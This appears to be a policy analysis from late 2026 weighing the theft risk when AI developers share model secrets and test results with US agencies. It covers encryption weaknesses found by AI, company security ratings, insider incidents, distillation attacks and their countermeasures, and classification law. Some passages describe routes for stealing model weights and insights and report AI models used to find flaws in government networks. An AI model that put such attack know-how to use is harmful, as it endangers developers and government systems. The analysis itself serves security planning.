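VandeHei's report for Axios says that "the secret held for months", but the weaknesses themselves may have been secret for less time. The talks that began in the summer were about unexpectedly fast progress, and the companies could have found the weaknesses later. Their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), says that they found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and promptly told the government. They are withholding the exact dates. Anthropic's pause in October is the clearest evidence, and it suggests that the secret lasted at least several weeks before The Information's story.

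It is also unclear whether the November rumours came from an insider who said too much or from people guessing. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) describes widespread speculation that AI might soon settle a famous problem in computer science whose solution could disrupt modern cryptography, so someone could have invented a story about broken encryption without inside knowledge.

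Anthropic's announcement on November 30 seemed to end the rumours. Its researchers had used unreleased models to find a new attack on the mathematics of two standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Two days later the NSA's notice made clear that there was something else, and the speculation resumed. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) illustrates how quickly a partial disclosure can be exaggerated. The NSA had announced discoveries that affected the security of some encryption, but no one had announced breaking it.

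The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and chose not to publish their methods. They also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Just as important, the people who knew the method had little reason to publish it. Anyone could complain about the pause without explaining the mathematics, as the sources who spoke to Reuters did. The White House framework was much easier to leak, because a source could describe its main terms in a phone call and might gain something from the publicity.

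These events count against the claim that any secret shared with Washington will soon be in the newspapers. The NSA and CAISI both knew that the companies were making rapid progress, and at least one allied agency was told within a week of the story breaking. Yet no details that would let an outsider repeat the work have appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this kind of research. He called encryption a special case, so he was not endorsing sharing everything.

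The secret is worth less now than it was in October because other researchers know there is something to find. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA issued guidance telling operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. A foreign mathematician could start with that list, although the NSA may have wanted some of the methods removed for reasons unrelated to the weaknesses. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would continue any research that Americans had to stop, and that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math".

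Officials had good reasons to give the warning anyway. Banks and websites need years to replace their encryption, and they had no reason to hurry until they knew about the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The warning also gave attackers a hint, but that is a sensible trade if the hint is vague and defenders use the extra time.

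Bitcoin depends on cryptography, and its price fell sharply after the NSA announced the warning. Someone who knew the date in advance could also have profited by trading on it, like the traders in the SEC case. Agencies that plan such an announcement should record who knows the date and bar those people from trading.

### Why public silence says little about spies

A source talks to a reporter to inform the public, but a spy wants the public not to find out. So if China had copied the method from an agency or a company in October, the public record in December could look exactly as it does now.

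The silence is much weaker evidence against theft by a spy than against a leak to a reporter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that a spy had stolen the method, and a 5% chance that such a theft would have become public by early December. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate of theft only to about 9.5%. Suppose they also thought there was a 10% chance that someone had given the method to a reporter, and a 90% chance that the reporter would have published it by then. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 1%.

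The chance that a theft would have been discovered so soon may be lower than 5%. The OCC took about 21 months to detect the intruder in its email, but the companies had been discussing encryption with the government only since the summer.

A government with the method would also have an unusually strong reason to keep quiet, because revealing it would make everyone change their encryption faster. The NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of unlocking it later. A spy agency could work on messages it had recorded years earlier without touching the sender's network or alerting the sender.

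Investigators have better evidence than the newspapers do, such as records of who opened the files and intelligence on what foreign governments are doing. A foreign government suddenly replacing the affected encryption on its own networks might have been a clue. That clue has been much less useful since December 2, because the NSA has given every government a reason to replace that encryption.

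## How much risk does a government copy add to the risk at the company?

A foreign government that has the method for attacking widely used encryption could have taken it from OpenAI or Anthropic instead of the NSA. A company that tells the government nothing still has to protect its own copy of a secret. The trade-secret objection therefore depends on how much risk the government's copy adds to the risk the company already runs.

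### The basic calculation

Let c be the chance that someone steals a particular file from the company in a given year, and g the chance that someone steals it from an agency. Suppose that both hold the same file, and that a theft from one makes a theft from the other neither more nor less likely. The secret survives the year only if both copies do, so:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − g) = c + g(1 − c)

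The company's copy would face a theft risk of c anyway, so an agency copy with a theft risk of g adds g(1 − c). This is a little less than g, because a theft from the agency makes no difference if the same thief already has the company's copy.

As a made-up example, if the company has a 10% chance of losing the file and the agency has an independent 5% chance, the agency's copy adds 5% × 90%, or 4.5 percentage points. The total risk rises from 10% to 14.5%, a large increase even though the agency is only half as likely as the company to lose the file.

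Poor security at companies is a weak reason to dismiss the risk from a government copy. Under the formula, if the company had a 50% chance of losing the file each year, the agency would still add 2.5 percentage points. The added risk is negligible only when the company is almost certain to lose the file anyway.

The risk rises substantially with the number of recipients. If five agencies hold the file and each has a 5% chance of losing it, the chance of at least one theft from an agency is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Including the company, the total is about 30%. Each agency would have to cut its risk to about 1% to bring the five agencies' combined risk down to the 5% of a single agency.

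The formula also leaves out the harm a second theft can do. If a criminal took the file from the company and a foreign state took it from the agency, both could do damage. A better measure in that case is the expected number of thefts, c + g, which is 0.15 a year in the first example.

### How secure are the AI companies?

No public evidence gives a reliable number for c, but there are ratings of how capable an attacker the companies could stop. The most widely used scale comes from RAND, a research organisation that has long worked on US national security. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protecting weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to knowledge of how to build better models. The table simplifies the scale and lists that paper's measures for protecting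 this knowledge in the last column.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What a company would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Those less capable than organised crime | Basic security that most companies could adopt quickly |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and some insiders | Classify its data, watch for insider threats, divide its network and check its suppliers |
| 4–5 | Hackers working for states, with level 5 for the most capable | Work in isolated, shielded facilities, vet staff to government standards and restrict researchers' travel and communication |

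A company can protect different secrets at different levels. For example, its weights might be at level 4 and its training methods only at level 2.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3.

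Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because an outsider can miss weaknesses as well as secret defences.

Anthropic's account also supports the main conclusion, that a capable state could probably get in. In its August 2026 risk report, which a security blogger summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company wrote that its protections for weights were meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

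Anthropic narrowed its security aims in May 2025. Until then, its internal standard, ASL-3 (which is on a separate scale from SL3), had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff whom a foreign state has recruited or coerced. The revised standard excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Recruiting employees is one of the oldest ways to steal secrets, so the change matters for espionage, although Anthropic (2026) describes it as a minor revision.

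Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval for access and limits on how much data can leave its network. The public version of the risk report omits caveats on six of them and doesn't identify which six. A government with the full version could judge the company's security much better, but so could anyone who stole it.

Rosen said that better security could slow companies' research, because they would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Companies are hiring people who understand state espionage. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

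A level 3 rating also means that c depends heavily on who is attacking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals have a 2% chance of stealing a file from the company and a 3% chance of stealing it from the agency. The agency would more than double the risk from criminals, from 2% to about 5%. If a foreign state had a 30% chance at the company and a 20% chance at the agency, the agency would add 14 percentage points, but the total risk would rise by less than half, from 30% to 44%. Developers that mainly fear criminals may therefore have more reason to worry about a careless agency than developers that mainly fear China.

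### What has gone wrong at the companies

The known incidents have mostly involved employees, contractors and ordinary office systems. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against a Google employee accused of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. That case is closer to what objectors fear officials would do, although the accused worked for Google, not the government.

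In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the breach and said that nobody had reached the weights. The incident is much like the exposure of xAI's keys, except that no government employee was involved.

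Anthropic also disclosed a larger lapse. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biological requests were off for everyone who rated its models' answers through outside vendors. About 50,000 people had this access, and only the vendors had vetted them. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. A government testing team with reduced safeguards would be much smaller, although its members would probably have a better idea of what to ask.

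In OpenAI's most recent case, on September 30, 2026, staff found a recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room and plugged into a USB port. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI used its own models to trace the device and identified an engineer who had allegedly planted it a few days earlier. The company fired the engineer and told the FBI, which made an arrest on October 9. OpenAI said it had evidence of plans to plant more devices.

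OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. But executives can discuss a training method or a launch date aloud, so a recorder could capture valuable secrets without anyone accessing a computer. The criminal complaint doesn't explain why the engineer wanted the recordings, so it's too early to call this foreign espionage. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers said the case showed that AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can access.

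None of these incidents is known to have included the theft of a company's model weights. There are too few of them to estimate c, and other thefts may never become public. A company that discovers a spy has commercial reasons to keep quiet, so the published incidents probably make companies look safer than they are.

### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. They identified 44 ways to steal such insights, and the experts they consulted thought attacks using people were highly feasible even for weak attackers. An employee might accidentally reveal an idea in a conference talk or over dinner.

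The insights are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who stole a year's worth of progress could do almost three times as much with the same computers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main advice is to compartmentalise, meaning to divide information so that few people know all of it. Whether telling officials would undermine this depends on how many people already know. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 0.1% chance (again an invented figure) of leaking it in a year. If 200 employees know it, telling five officials raises the yearly risk from about 18.1% to 18.5%. If only five employees know it, telling five officials doubles the risk, from about 0.5% to 1%.

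A company has a weak case for refusing to tell a few carefully chosen officials about its methods if it shares them freely among its own staff, and a much stronger case if it has compartmentalised its work. But officials often don't need to know the methods. For example, they can test whether a model helps with hacking without knowing how the company trained it.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

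Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven labs based in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of doing this to its models since February, according to CyberScoop. One distillation case involved Anthropic's most capable model families, Fable and Mythos, according to the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

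A model's reasoning is especially useful to anyone training another model to imitate it, so Anthropic gives users only a summary of that reasoning. For Fable 5, Anthropic also has a smaller model shorten the notes that Fable writes between steps of a task. When Anthropic trained other models on the protected answers, they improved clearly less at coding and hacking than with unprotected answers, but the results for biology were mixed. The company admitted that the defences were not yet very robust against deliberate attempts to get round them.

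Distillation gives a rival an imitation of the model, but not the company's security plans, its unpublished test results or the details of a flaw that the model found in someone else's software.

An agency's test records could be a better source than the public product for someone trying to distill a model. Anthropic counts about 10,000 conversations as enough for a successful distillation attack, provided they produce a real improvement in the copy. A thorough government evaluation might generate that many, perhaps including reasoning that ordinary users never see. The agency needs some of these records to check its findings, but it could delete most of them after the review.

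Stopping distillation may also make break-ins more likely. Anthropic noted that as it closes the easier ways to copy its models, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. It expects the weights to get harder to protect for other reasons too, including the growing number of data centres it uses.

### What changes when the assumptions change

The basic formula assumes that thefts from the company and the agency are independent, but they often wouldn't be, because the two may use the same suppliers. The hackers who read Commerce Department email in 2023 used a stolen Microsoft key, and a similar theft could expose a company that used the same service. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a shared supplier's failure exposes both copies, while the company's total risk (c) stays at 10% and the agency's (g) at 5%. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is then about 12.8% instead of 14.5%,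 because more of the thefts from the agency would coincide with thefts from the company.

Other connections make sharing more dangerous. A thief who fails to get into the company may try the agency next, so g could rise as the company improves its defences. A thief could also use a file from the agency to break into the company, just as someone might use the security plans that CISA held to break into chemical plants. In that case the government copy adds g(1 − c) to the risk and also raises c.

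An agency usually holds far less information about a model than the company does. Suppose the company would lose 100 units if everything it knows about a model leaked, and 5 units if the agency's file leaked. A 10% annual chance of a leak at the company gives an expected loss of 10 units a year. The agency adds a 4.5% chance of losing 5 units, or about 0.2 units a year, which raises the expected loss by roughly 2%. If the agency held everything, it would add 4.5 units and raise the expected loss by 45%. Removing sensitive details from the agency's file can therefore reduce the added risk much more than moderately improving the agency's security.

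But an agency may also produce secrets of its own. If CAISI finds a way past a model's safeguards and hasn't yet told the developer, nobody can steal that finding from the company. For that finding, c is zero, so all of the agency's 5% is added risk.

Theft does less harm once the information is out of date. If a test result is useful for only three months, a 5% yearly chance of theft means about a 1.3% chance that it is stolen while it is still useful. This assumes that the thief has not already broken in. At the OCC, an intruder read email for about 21 months. If such break-ins start at a rate of 5% a year and each lasts 21 months, there is almost a 9% chance that an intruder is already inside when a new file arrives and can read it the same day.

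Contact with the government could also make the company safer. In the original example, sharing the file leaves the total risk unchanged if it helps the company cut its own risk from 10% to about 5.3%, which is hard to do. If the agency's risk is only 1%, the company needs to cut its own risk only to about 9.1%, which one good warning about a planned attack might achieve.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, propose that the government help companies by sharing intelligence about threats, having its own experts try to break into the companies' systems, and giving companies access to its programmes for vetting staff. Rosen also wants companies to receive classified threat assessments.

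Most of this help doesn't require a company to hand over information about an unreleased model. OpenAI got the FBI's help by reporting a recorder, and the government could warn a company about Chinese hackers without having seen its test results. Still, intelligence agencies have limited staff, and they're more likely to protect a company if they know it has found something as valuable as a weakness in encryption.

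Mitch and colleagues expect voluntary help to improve security less than any of the three sets of security rules they considered. They think mandatory standards enforced by the government would improve it the most, and might protect companies against foreign states. But under that plan, developers would have to give the government their security plans and quarterly risk reports, so the policy most likely to reduce c would create some of the files most useful to someone planning a break-in.

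### Why one agency could be a richer target than any company

An objector can accept that AI companies have poor security and still oppose giving the same secrets to an agency with poor security, because the company's weakness is a reason to strengthen its own protections. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require AI labs to do much more. If they did, the agency would account for a larger share of the risk. Suppose a company spent heavily on security and cut its risk from 10% to 1% while the agency's stayed at 5%. The total would be about 6%, and more than four-fifths of it would come from the agency.

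The objector can also point out that an agency collects secrets from several competitors. CAISI has agreements with five developers. If each developer has a 10% chance per year of having its file stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance that all five files are stolen in the same year is one in 100,000. If an agency with a 5% annual risk keeps all five files together, the chance of losing them all in a year is at least 5%.

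Storing five companies' risk summaries at one agency doesn't by itself increase the average number stolen from the government. If the agency has a 5% chance of losing all five, the average loss is the same as if five agencies each held one summary and had a 5% chance of losing it. But hackers choose their targets, and one who wouldn't bother with a single company's summary might spend months trying to get all five. If that raised the agency's risk from 5% to 10%, the expected number of stolen summaries would double.

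The files may also be more useful to a spy together than separately. A spy who had all five could see which developer was ahead, which dangerous abilities were appearing in every developer's models, and whether one trick got past every company's safeguards. A spy who broke into a single developer would probably not find such a complete comparison, because no developer is likely to have one.

Holding the information in one place has some advantages for defenders. Guarding one collection well costs less than guarding five, and one agency can employ better security staff than five small offices could. Companies also concentrate risk when they use the same cloud providers and contractors. But a central collection is safer only if someone pays to protect it as a high-value target, and CAISI's uncertain legal position makes it hard for a developer to count on that protection.

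An agency could reduce the danger by keeping each company's files on a separate system with its own staff and passwords, so that a single break-in would expose only one company's files. Evaluators who compare models would still need results from several companies. They could work from a short summary instead of the underlying files, but that summary would also be worth stealing.

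## Does classified handling keep the information safe?

US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive files on separate networks and in guarded rooms, and could keep a developer's files there too. Those files would then be much harder to steal over the internet than files in an ordinary agency's email. Classified handling does less to stop a trusted person from taking them, and it also keeps out many people who might notice mistakes in the government's tests.

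Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the main rules. Suppose the NSA tests an unreleased model and writes a report on how well it can break into computer networks. The report would go through these steps:

1. An official with the authority to classify information decides whether releasing the report could damage national security. That authority comes from the president, directly or by delegation, and the official must be able to describe the damage.
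2. The official chooses a level: Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.
3. The official marks the report with its level and with a date or event that ends the classification. Anyone who later uses the classified parts in another document must mark that document too.
4. Each reader needs a security clearance, which requires a background check like the ones that hackers copied from OPM, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement.
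5. Each reader also needs a work-related reason to see this particular report, known as a need to know. A general with a Top Secret clearance doesn't automatically qualify.
6. Readers open the report in an approved room, usually leaving their phones outside, on a computer whose network is separate from the internet.
7. The network logs who opened the report, so security staff can look for people who read or copy more than their work requires.

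Classification also brings stronger legal protection. An official who leaks defence secrets can face ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. FOIA has a separate exemption for properly classified records, so the NSA could refuse a request for the report without showing that it contained confidential commercial information.

An agency can keep unclassified files in the same rooms and on the same networks as classified ones. A model's launch date probably wouldn't qualify for classification, because leaking it would annoy the company without damaging the country, but the NSA could still keep it on a classified network. A hacker would face the same obstacles as with a classified file, though the heavier penalties for leaking classified information might not apply.

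The third step works poorly for AI. Officials who can't name an earlier date normally classify information for ten years, and sometimes for up to 25, but most test results on a new model are out of date within months. Officials could avoid such long periods by naming the model's public release as the event that ends the classification.

### When can officials classify a company's own work?

Executive Order 13526 lets the government classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. A company's discovery doesn't become classified just because it is dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in encryption through their own research, so the NSA could classify its analysis of those weaknesses but had no obvious power under the order to classify the companies' notes. That may be one reason the administration asked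 the companies to pause the work.

The government would have more power if it had paid for the research, or if the company had used classified information in it. It is unclear how much control the NSA has over a report that a company writes on its own and then sends to the agency, because the agency didn't originate the information. Its control over the evaluators' own notes on the report is much clearer.

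The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, avoid embarrassment, or restrain competition. So the NSA could not properly classify a training method just to preserve Anthropic's lead over Google. It would need to argue that the method mattered to national security, for example because a foreign military could use it.

Two older laws reach private work more directly:

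| | Executive Order 13526 | Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Atomic Energy Act (1954) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced by or for it | Inventions in patent applications | Data on nuclear weapons, and on making and using the special nuclear materials that fuel them |
| Who has to act | An authorised official | The patent office, at a defence agency's request | Nobody; the data are secret from the start |
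| Likely use in AI | The government's own test results | A new method that a company tries to patent | A model's answers about weapon design |

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret, even if the government had no part in it. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. The inventor can ask the government for compensation, but faces up to two years in prison for breaking the order. In 1978 the office issued an order to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, then withdrew it within months after protests. The Act has little effect on AI developers that protect their training methods as trade secrets, since they don't have to apply for patents.

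The Atomic Energy Act treats data on nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified them. The government reads this as covering even data that a private citizen worked out alone. In 1979 it won a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so the higher courts never decided whether applying the law this way is constitutional.

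If a model correctly explained part of a nuclear weapon's design during a test, its answer might be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. If so, the testers would have to handle it as classified, regardless of what the developer and the agency had agreed. No comparable law automatically classifies information about hacking or biological weapons.

The administration has also used export controls to restrict private models that it had not classified. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected that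 the order took good defensive tools away from the people who protect computer networks. The US had never before applied export controls directly to an AI model, and the legal basis for doing so is in dispute.

### What the June order promises developers

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the government's test classified but doesn't require agencies to classify the models. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses that process to decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how close its model came to the threshold.

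Officials had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify. The developer can then give the government up to 30 days' early access and help choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, permitted use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to the framework and does not itself require the model to be on a classified network.

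A developer would have trouble enforcing the order's terms. The final section states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, its agencies or its employees. If an official leaked a developer's test results, the developer could not sue for breach of the order. It would need a signed agreement with the agency or a claim under some other law.

Some of the information would also leave the government quickly. After at most 30 days, the developer can give the model to trusted partners, and the order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate. Classified handling would still help protect the weights, because a hospital can use a model without having them, but it would be less useful for hiding the model's capabilities once hundreds of hospital technicians have tried it.

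The order also creates a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the patches. The Treasury Department leads it together with other agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators. A list of unpatched flaws is among the most dangerous files in the scheme, but officials can't keep it entirely secret, because programmers without clearances have to write the patches and other people have to install them.

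### What is known about the August framework

The White House has not published the framework, despite a lawsuit seeking its release. The best account of its contents comes from people briefed on the August meetings, who told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*) that models under review would be stored in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. They did not say who would run these environments. If the developer ran them, there might be no government copy of the model to steal.

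The framework would also limit use of a model by "employees" during the 30 days. Axios does not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, says the wording seems to mean the company's own staff.

The two readings would have different effects. A limit on government employees is an ordinary need-to-know rule, which lowers the risk that an official leaks something. A limit on the developer's employees would lower the risk of theft at the company for a month and stop the company from using the model to build the next one. But unless the framework exempted the developer's safety staff, the limit could keep them from fixing faults the government had just found.

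The framework covers only closed models. This makes some sense for secrecy, since a developer that plans to publish its weights has only a few weeks of it to protect. But Nolan points out that this leaves out the models that most worry Washington, the open ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The government can at least download and test those without anyone's permission once they are released.

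Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This is good for security, because the agency would hold fewer versions and each would soon be public anyway. But reviewers would see little of the models that companies use internally for months, which most concerned Stix and colleagues.

### What Mythos found in classified systems

In 2026, US intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in their own classified systems. Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on June 11 that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, as his source.

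An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account. According to Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that does not mean it was able to exploit them in that time.

Neither account is easy to check. Warner was repeating what someone else had said, while arguing for mandatory tests of new models. The official may have wanted to reassure people, and the NSA declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later wrote that taking the remark literally would be a mistake, and that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under particular conditions. Some people on social media went further than Warner, claiming an AI had hacked the NSA. But the agencies were testing their own defences, and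 *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that nobody has claimed the exercise compromised a real system.

How serious the result is depends on where the testers started. If they gave Mythos a login on a classified network, the exercise showed how much damage an insider or an intruder already on the network could do. If the model started from the public internet, the separation between the networks had failed, which would be far worse. The public accounts don't settle this, but a login on a classified network is more likely, because a test that crossed from the internet into "almost all" classified systems would probably have caused an emergency.

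Even on the narrower account, developers should not assume that a classified network is well built on the inside. Few outsiders can attack it, so its owners may discover its flaws more slowly than the owners of a public website would. The exercise gave the agencies a chance to fix the flaws Mythos found. The agencies shouldn't rely on Mythos being hard to get, because the experts who objected to the export controls told the government that other models were also good at finding flaws.

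### How secrets leave a classified network

Keeping classified networks separate has not always kept malware out. In 2008 someone put an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the malware spread to both classified and unclassified systems. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, disclosed the breach in 2010 and called it the most significant ever of US military computers. Staff still have to move files onto classified networks, and each model or test report that a developer delivers gives a spy another opportunity to tamper with those files.

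Leaks by people with clearances are a more common problem. Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance because he maintained computer systems. He posted classified documents, including some about the war in Ukraine, to an online chat group. His superiors had caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and told him to stop, but he kept his access. He was arrested in April 2023 and later sentenced to 15 years in prison.

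Teixeira had a clearance, had signed a nondisclosure agreement, worked in a guarded room and faced prison if he leaked, but none of this stopped him. The need-to-know rule also failed, because nobody enforced it. An AI agency would have the same difficulty with the technicians who maintain its test systems, because they need wide access to do their work but have no reason to read the results.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an ordinary agency has a 4% yearly chance of losing a file to hackers and a 1% chance of losing it to an insider, for a total of about 5%. If moving the file to a classified network cuts the hacking risk to 0.5% and leaves the insider risk unchanged, the total falls to about 1.5%, two-thirds of which comes from insiders. Reducing the number of people who can open the file would then lower the risk more than better firewalls would.

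### The break-ins at the CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department

In November 2026 news came out that hackers had broken into computer systems at several US agencies. On December 4 the *New York Times* reported that officials now thought hackers tied to China were most likely responsible. The officials were more confident about some of the cases than others:

| System | What it is for | How sure officials are that China-linked hackers did it |
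|---|---|---|
| An intelligence system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Analysing news, commercial data and other open sources | Quite confident |
| The FBI's National Crime Information Center | Sharing criminal records across the country | Likely, according to some officials and experts |
| An Agriculture Department system | Paying farmers | Likely, according to some officials and experts |

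None of the reports describes hackers reaching a classified network. A CIA official said that no classified systems were affected and that the agency had resolved the problem, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). That statement covers only the system the CIA and ODNI shared. The FBI and Agriculture Department systems serve police forces and farmers, so neither is likely to be on a classified network.

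Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, also mentions an intrusion at the NSA. This probably refers to a November 17 outage of NSANet, the agency's classified internal network. The NSA blamed routine maintenance, according to Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence that hackers had caused it or the other outages that week. Such outages are still a small risk for developers, because if officials can examine a model only on one network, each day the network is down leaves one less day for a 30-day review.

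The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released in the summer for defending networks. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, reports that it typically bombards a target with attacks on known, unpatched flaws. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds hacking tools, said that attacking this fast means giving up stealth and depth. A tool like this is well suited to attacking systems connected to the internet, but not isolated networks.

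The break-ins are therefore weak evidence that classified networks are safer, since a quieter intrusion into a classified network might never become public. It is also unclear how serious even the known breaches were. China denies such accusations, and the FBI did not immediately respond to questions, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

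Unclassified systems can also reveal a lot about classified work. Ben Bernstein, of the security company Huntress, told Starks that a spy who saw what CIA analysts were searching for would learn the agency's priorities and blind spots "without ever touching a classified file". An AI agency might test a model on a classified network but arrange the visit by ordinary email. The emails would show which company had a new model, which experts the agency had called in and perhaps whether they had asked for a second week. A developer should ask where the agency keeps its scheduling records as well as the model.

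### What the secrecy costs

Fewer people can check classified work. The best person to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus may be a university biologist without a clearance, who would have to wait for a background check before opening the file. If the NSA classified its findings about a model, the developer's engineers who could fix it might not be allowed to read them. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, who normally can't get a US clearance.

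The advantage of a secret benchmark is that developers can't train their models on its questions, but mistakes in it may last longer. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a model must solve 60 to count as dangerous. If errors make ten of the tasks impossible, a model that can solve 65% of the other 90 would score 58 or 59 and would not be designated as dangerous. If the benchmark were public, outside researchers would probably notice that no model ever solved those ten tasks. Finding the errors in a classified benchmark depends on a small group of officials questioning their own work.

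The public already gets less information about the government's AI testing than it used to. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) gives a similar account, possibly based on the same story. In November, the Associated Press separately reported that the unit had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

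The halt was only partial. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the first reports. The administration may have made an exception for Chinese models, or for models that anyone can download, since a report on such a model wouldn't reveal an American company's secrets. Either rule would be defensible, but the administration hasn't publicly said which it follows, if any.

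Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wants CAISI to publish as much as it can. He argued in a statement that its research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). This commercial argument for openness applies best to testing methods, because a company that learns how CAISI catches a model cheating on a test can improve its own tests without seeing anyone's results.

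Allies may be shut out too, though not always because of classification. Export controls in June cut off Britain's AI Security Institute from Mythos, which wasn't classified, but the institute was testing Mythos 5 by July. The US also routinely shares classified information with Britain, and the NSA briefed British officials on the encryption findings. Axios reports that it is unclear whether any foreign government can be a "trusted partner" under the August framework.

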